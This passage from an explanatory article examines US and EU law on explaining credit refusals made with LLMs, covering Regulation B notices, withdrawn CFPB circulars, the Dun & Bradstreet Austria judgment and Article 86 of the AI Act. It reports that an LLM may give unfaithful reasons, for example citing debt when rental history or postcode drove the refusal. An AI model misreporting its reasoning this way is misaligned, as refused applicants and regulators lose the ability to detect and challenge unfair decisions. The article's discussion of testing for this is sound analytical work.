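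The lender would need to repeat this test on a large sample of refusals, and again whenever the model or the prompt changed. Freedman and Toni's results suggest that many of the stated reasons would fail it.

A lender that tested every refusal could write the notice from the test results and would not need the LLM's own explanation. This still might not satisfy a regulator, because the commentary allows other methods of choosing reasons only if they give results substantially similar to those of the two point-based methods. There is no obvious way to show that for a model without points.

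It is much safer to use a scorecard for both the decision and the reasons, and to use the LLM at most to word those reasons. When an applicant's score is borderline and a second, judgemental assessment leads to refusal, the commentary requires reasons from both stages. A lender that used an LLM only for this second assessment would therefore still have to establish why the LLM's assessment led to refusal.

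### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 changes

The CFPB issued two circulars on complex models, in 2022 and 2023, and later withdrew both. According to Venable's *CFPB Weighs in on Credit Denials by Lenders When Using AI* (2023), the first affirmed that lenders who rely on complex algorithms still owe applicants a notice. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), stated that such lenders could not tick reasons on the CFPB's sample forms unless those were the accurate and specific reasons.

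The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons for the whole batch: it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. It also said that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

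The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars didn't create the duty. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the CFPB's regulation, contains the sample forms. Under the appendix to the Federal Reserve's own version of Regulation B, also on CustomsMobile, a lender can't tick the closest factor on the form if it didn't use that factor. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The second circular's basic answer doesn't seem to have gone beyond this. Lenders did lose an explicit statement about AI, and applicants lost some prospect of enforcement.

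The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The rule removes the provisions on *disparate impact*, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes run for profit. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October.

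The loss of disparate-impact liability makes accurate reasons more valuable. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice that names rental history gives the applicant a reason to investigate whether it served as a proxy for race, though it doesn't prove that it did. If an LLM used rental history but cited debt in its explanation, the applicant wouldn't know to investigate rental history.

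Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), the state's banks will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. That would help someone whose income was entered wrongly, but a list of the data an LLM received doesn't show which items affected its answer.

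### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law requires more explanation than a list of factors. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and CK asked for it.

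Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, so the explanation was simple and easy to read but seemed to contradict the decision. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the information was insufficient. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough, and CK went back to court.

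An expert appointed by the second court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. Together, these are more or less a scorecard with her points filled in. The expert also wanted her to see scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so she could check the explanation.

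The Court of Justice held, without adopting this list, that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The company can't avoid the duty by pointing out how complex its system is.

This counts against giving coefficients alone. If a bank sent a refused borrower 106 numbers on the log-odds scale, it would disclose its whole rule without explaining the decision. A scorecard with six plainly labelled rows might be simple enough, though the court didn't say so, and a bank would be wise to add a few sentences about what the points mean.

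An LLM's reasons can be concise and intelligible but wrong about what determined the answer, and then they also fail to describe the procedure "actually applied". The Court similarly said in CK's case that if the real assessment differed from the one she was told about, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. A bank couldn't defend false reasons by saying that nobody knows how its LLM decides, because the law doesn't accept complexity as an excuse.

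Under the judgment, the Austrian court could also find it sufficient to tell CK how far her data would have had to differ for the result to change, which is an explanation people can use. With a scorecard, one subtraction shows that the applicant who scored 160 needed 40 more points. If a lower level of debt is worth 65 points instead of her 25, the lender can tell her that this level would have been enough, with everything else unchanged.

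A lender that uses an LLM shouldn't ask the model how low an applicant's debts would have to be for approval, since LLMs often suggest changes that don't alter their own answers. The lender can instead search for the figure by submitting the application with lower and lower debts and running each version several times. The result would accurately describe the model's behaviour, even though nobody had looked inside the model.

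CK has a right to an accurate explanation, but not necessarily to everything she would need to check it. If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official with a scorecard's coefficients can recalculate the score. To check an LLM's score, the official would need the same version of the model and the same prompt, and would probably have to run it many times. A lender would therefore have to keep that version and the prompt available, which may be difficult if it rents the model from a company that retires old versions.

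### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if an employee makes the final choice. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the article, which lets people demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

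Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but it left Article 86 and the Act's general starting date unchanged. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August as the starting date for every remaining provision that the amendments didn't postpone.

Borrowers, though, may not be able to use this right yet. The amendments postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems like credit scoring. The first of those sections contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, according to the contents list beside *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover.

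Article 111, also amended, is a bigger obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a bank's existing credit model from Article 86 both now and after December 2027, unless the bank significantly changes the design. If a bank replaced its scorecard with a newly marketed LLM system in 2028, the new system would not be exempt. Borrowers refused by a fully automated system can still use the GDPR in the meantime.

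An article from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect, because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

The new right could matter most when a loan officer refuses a loan after reading an LLM's recommendation. The officer may believe that the applicant's debts were the reason, because the LLM's paragraph said so. But if the LLM recommended refusal mainly because of the postcode, explaining only the officer's reasoning would leave out the AI system's contribution, which Article 86 also requires the bank to explain.
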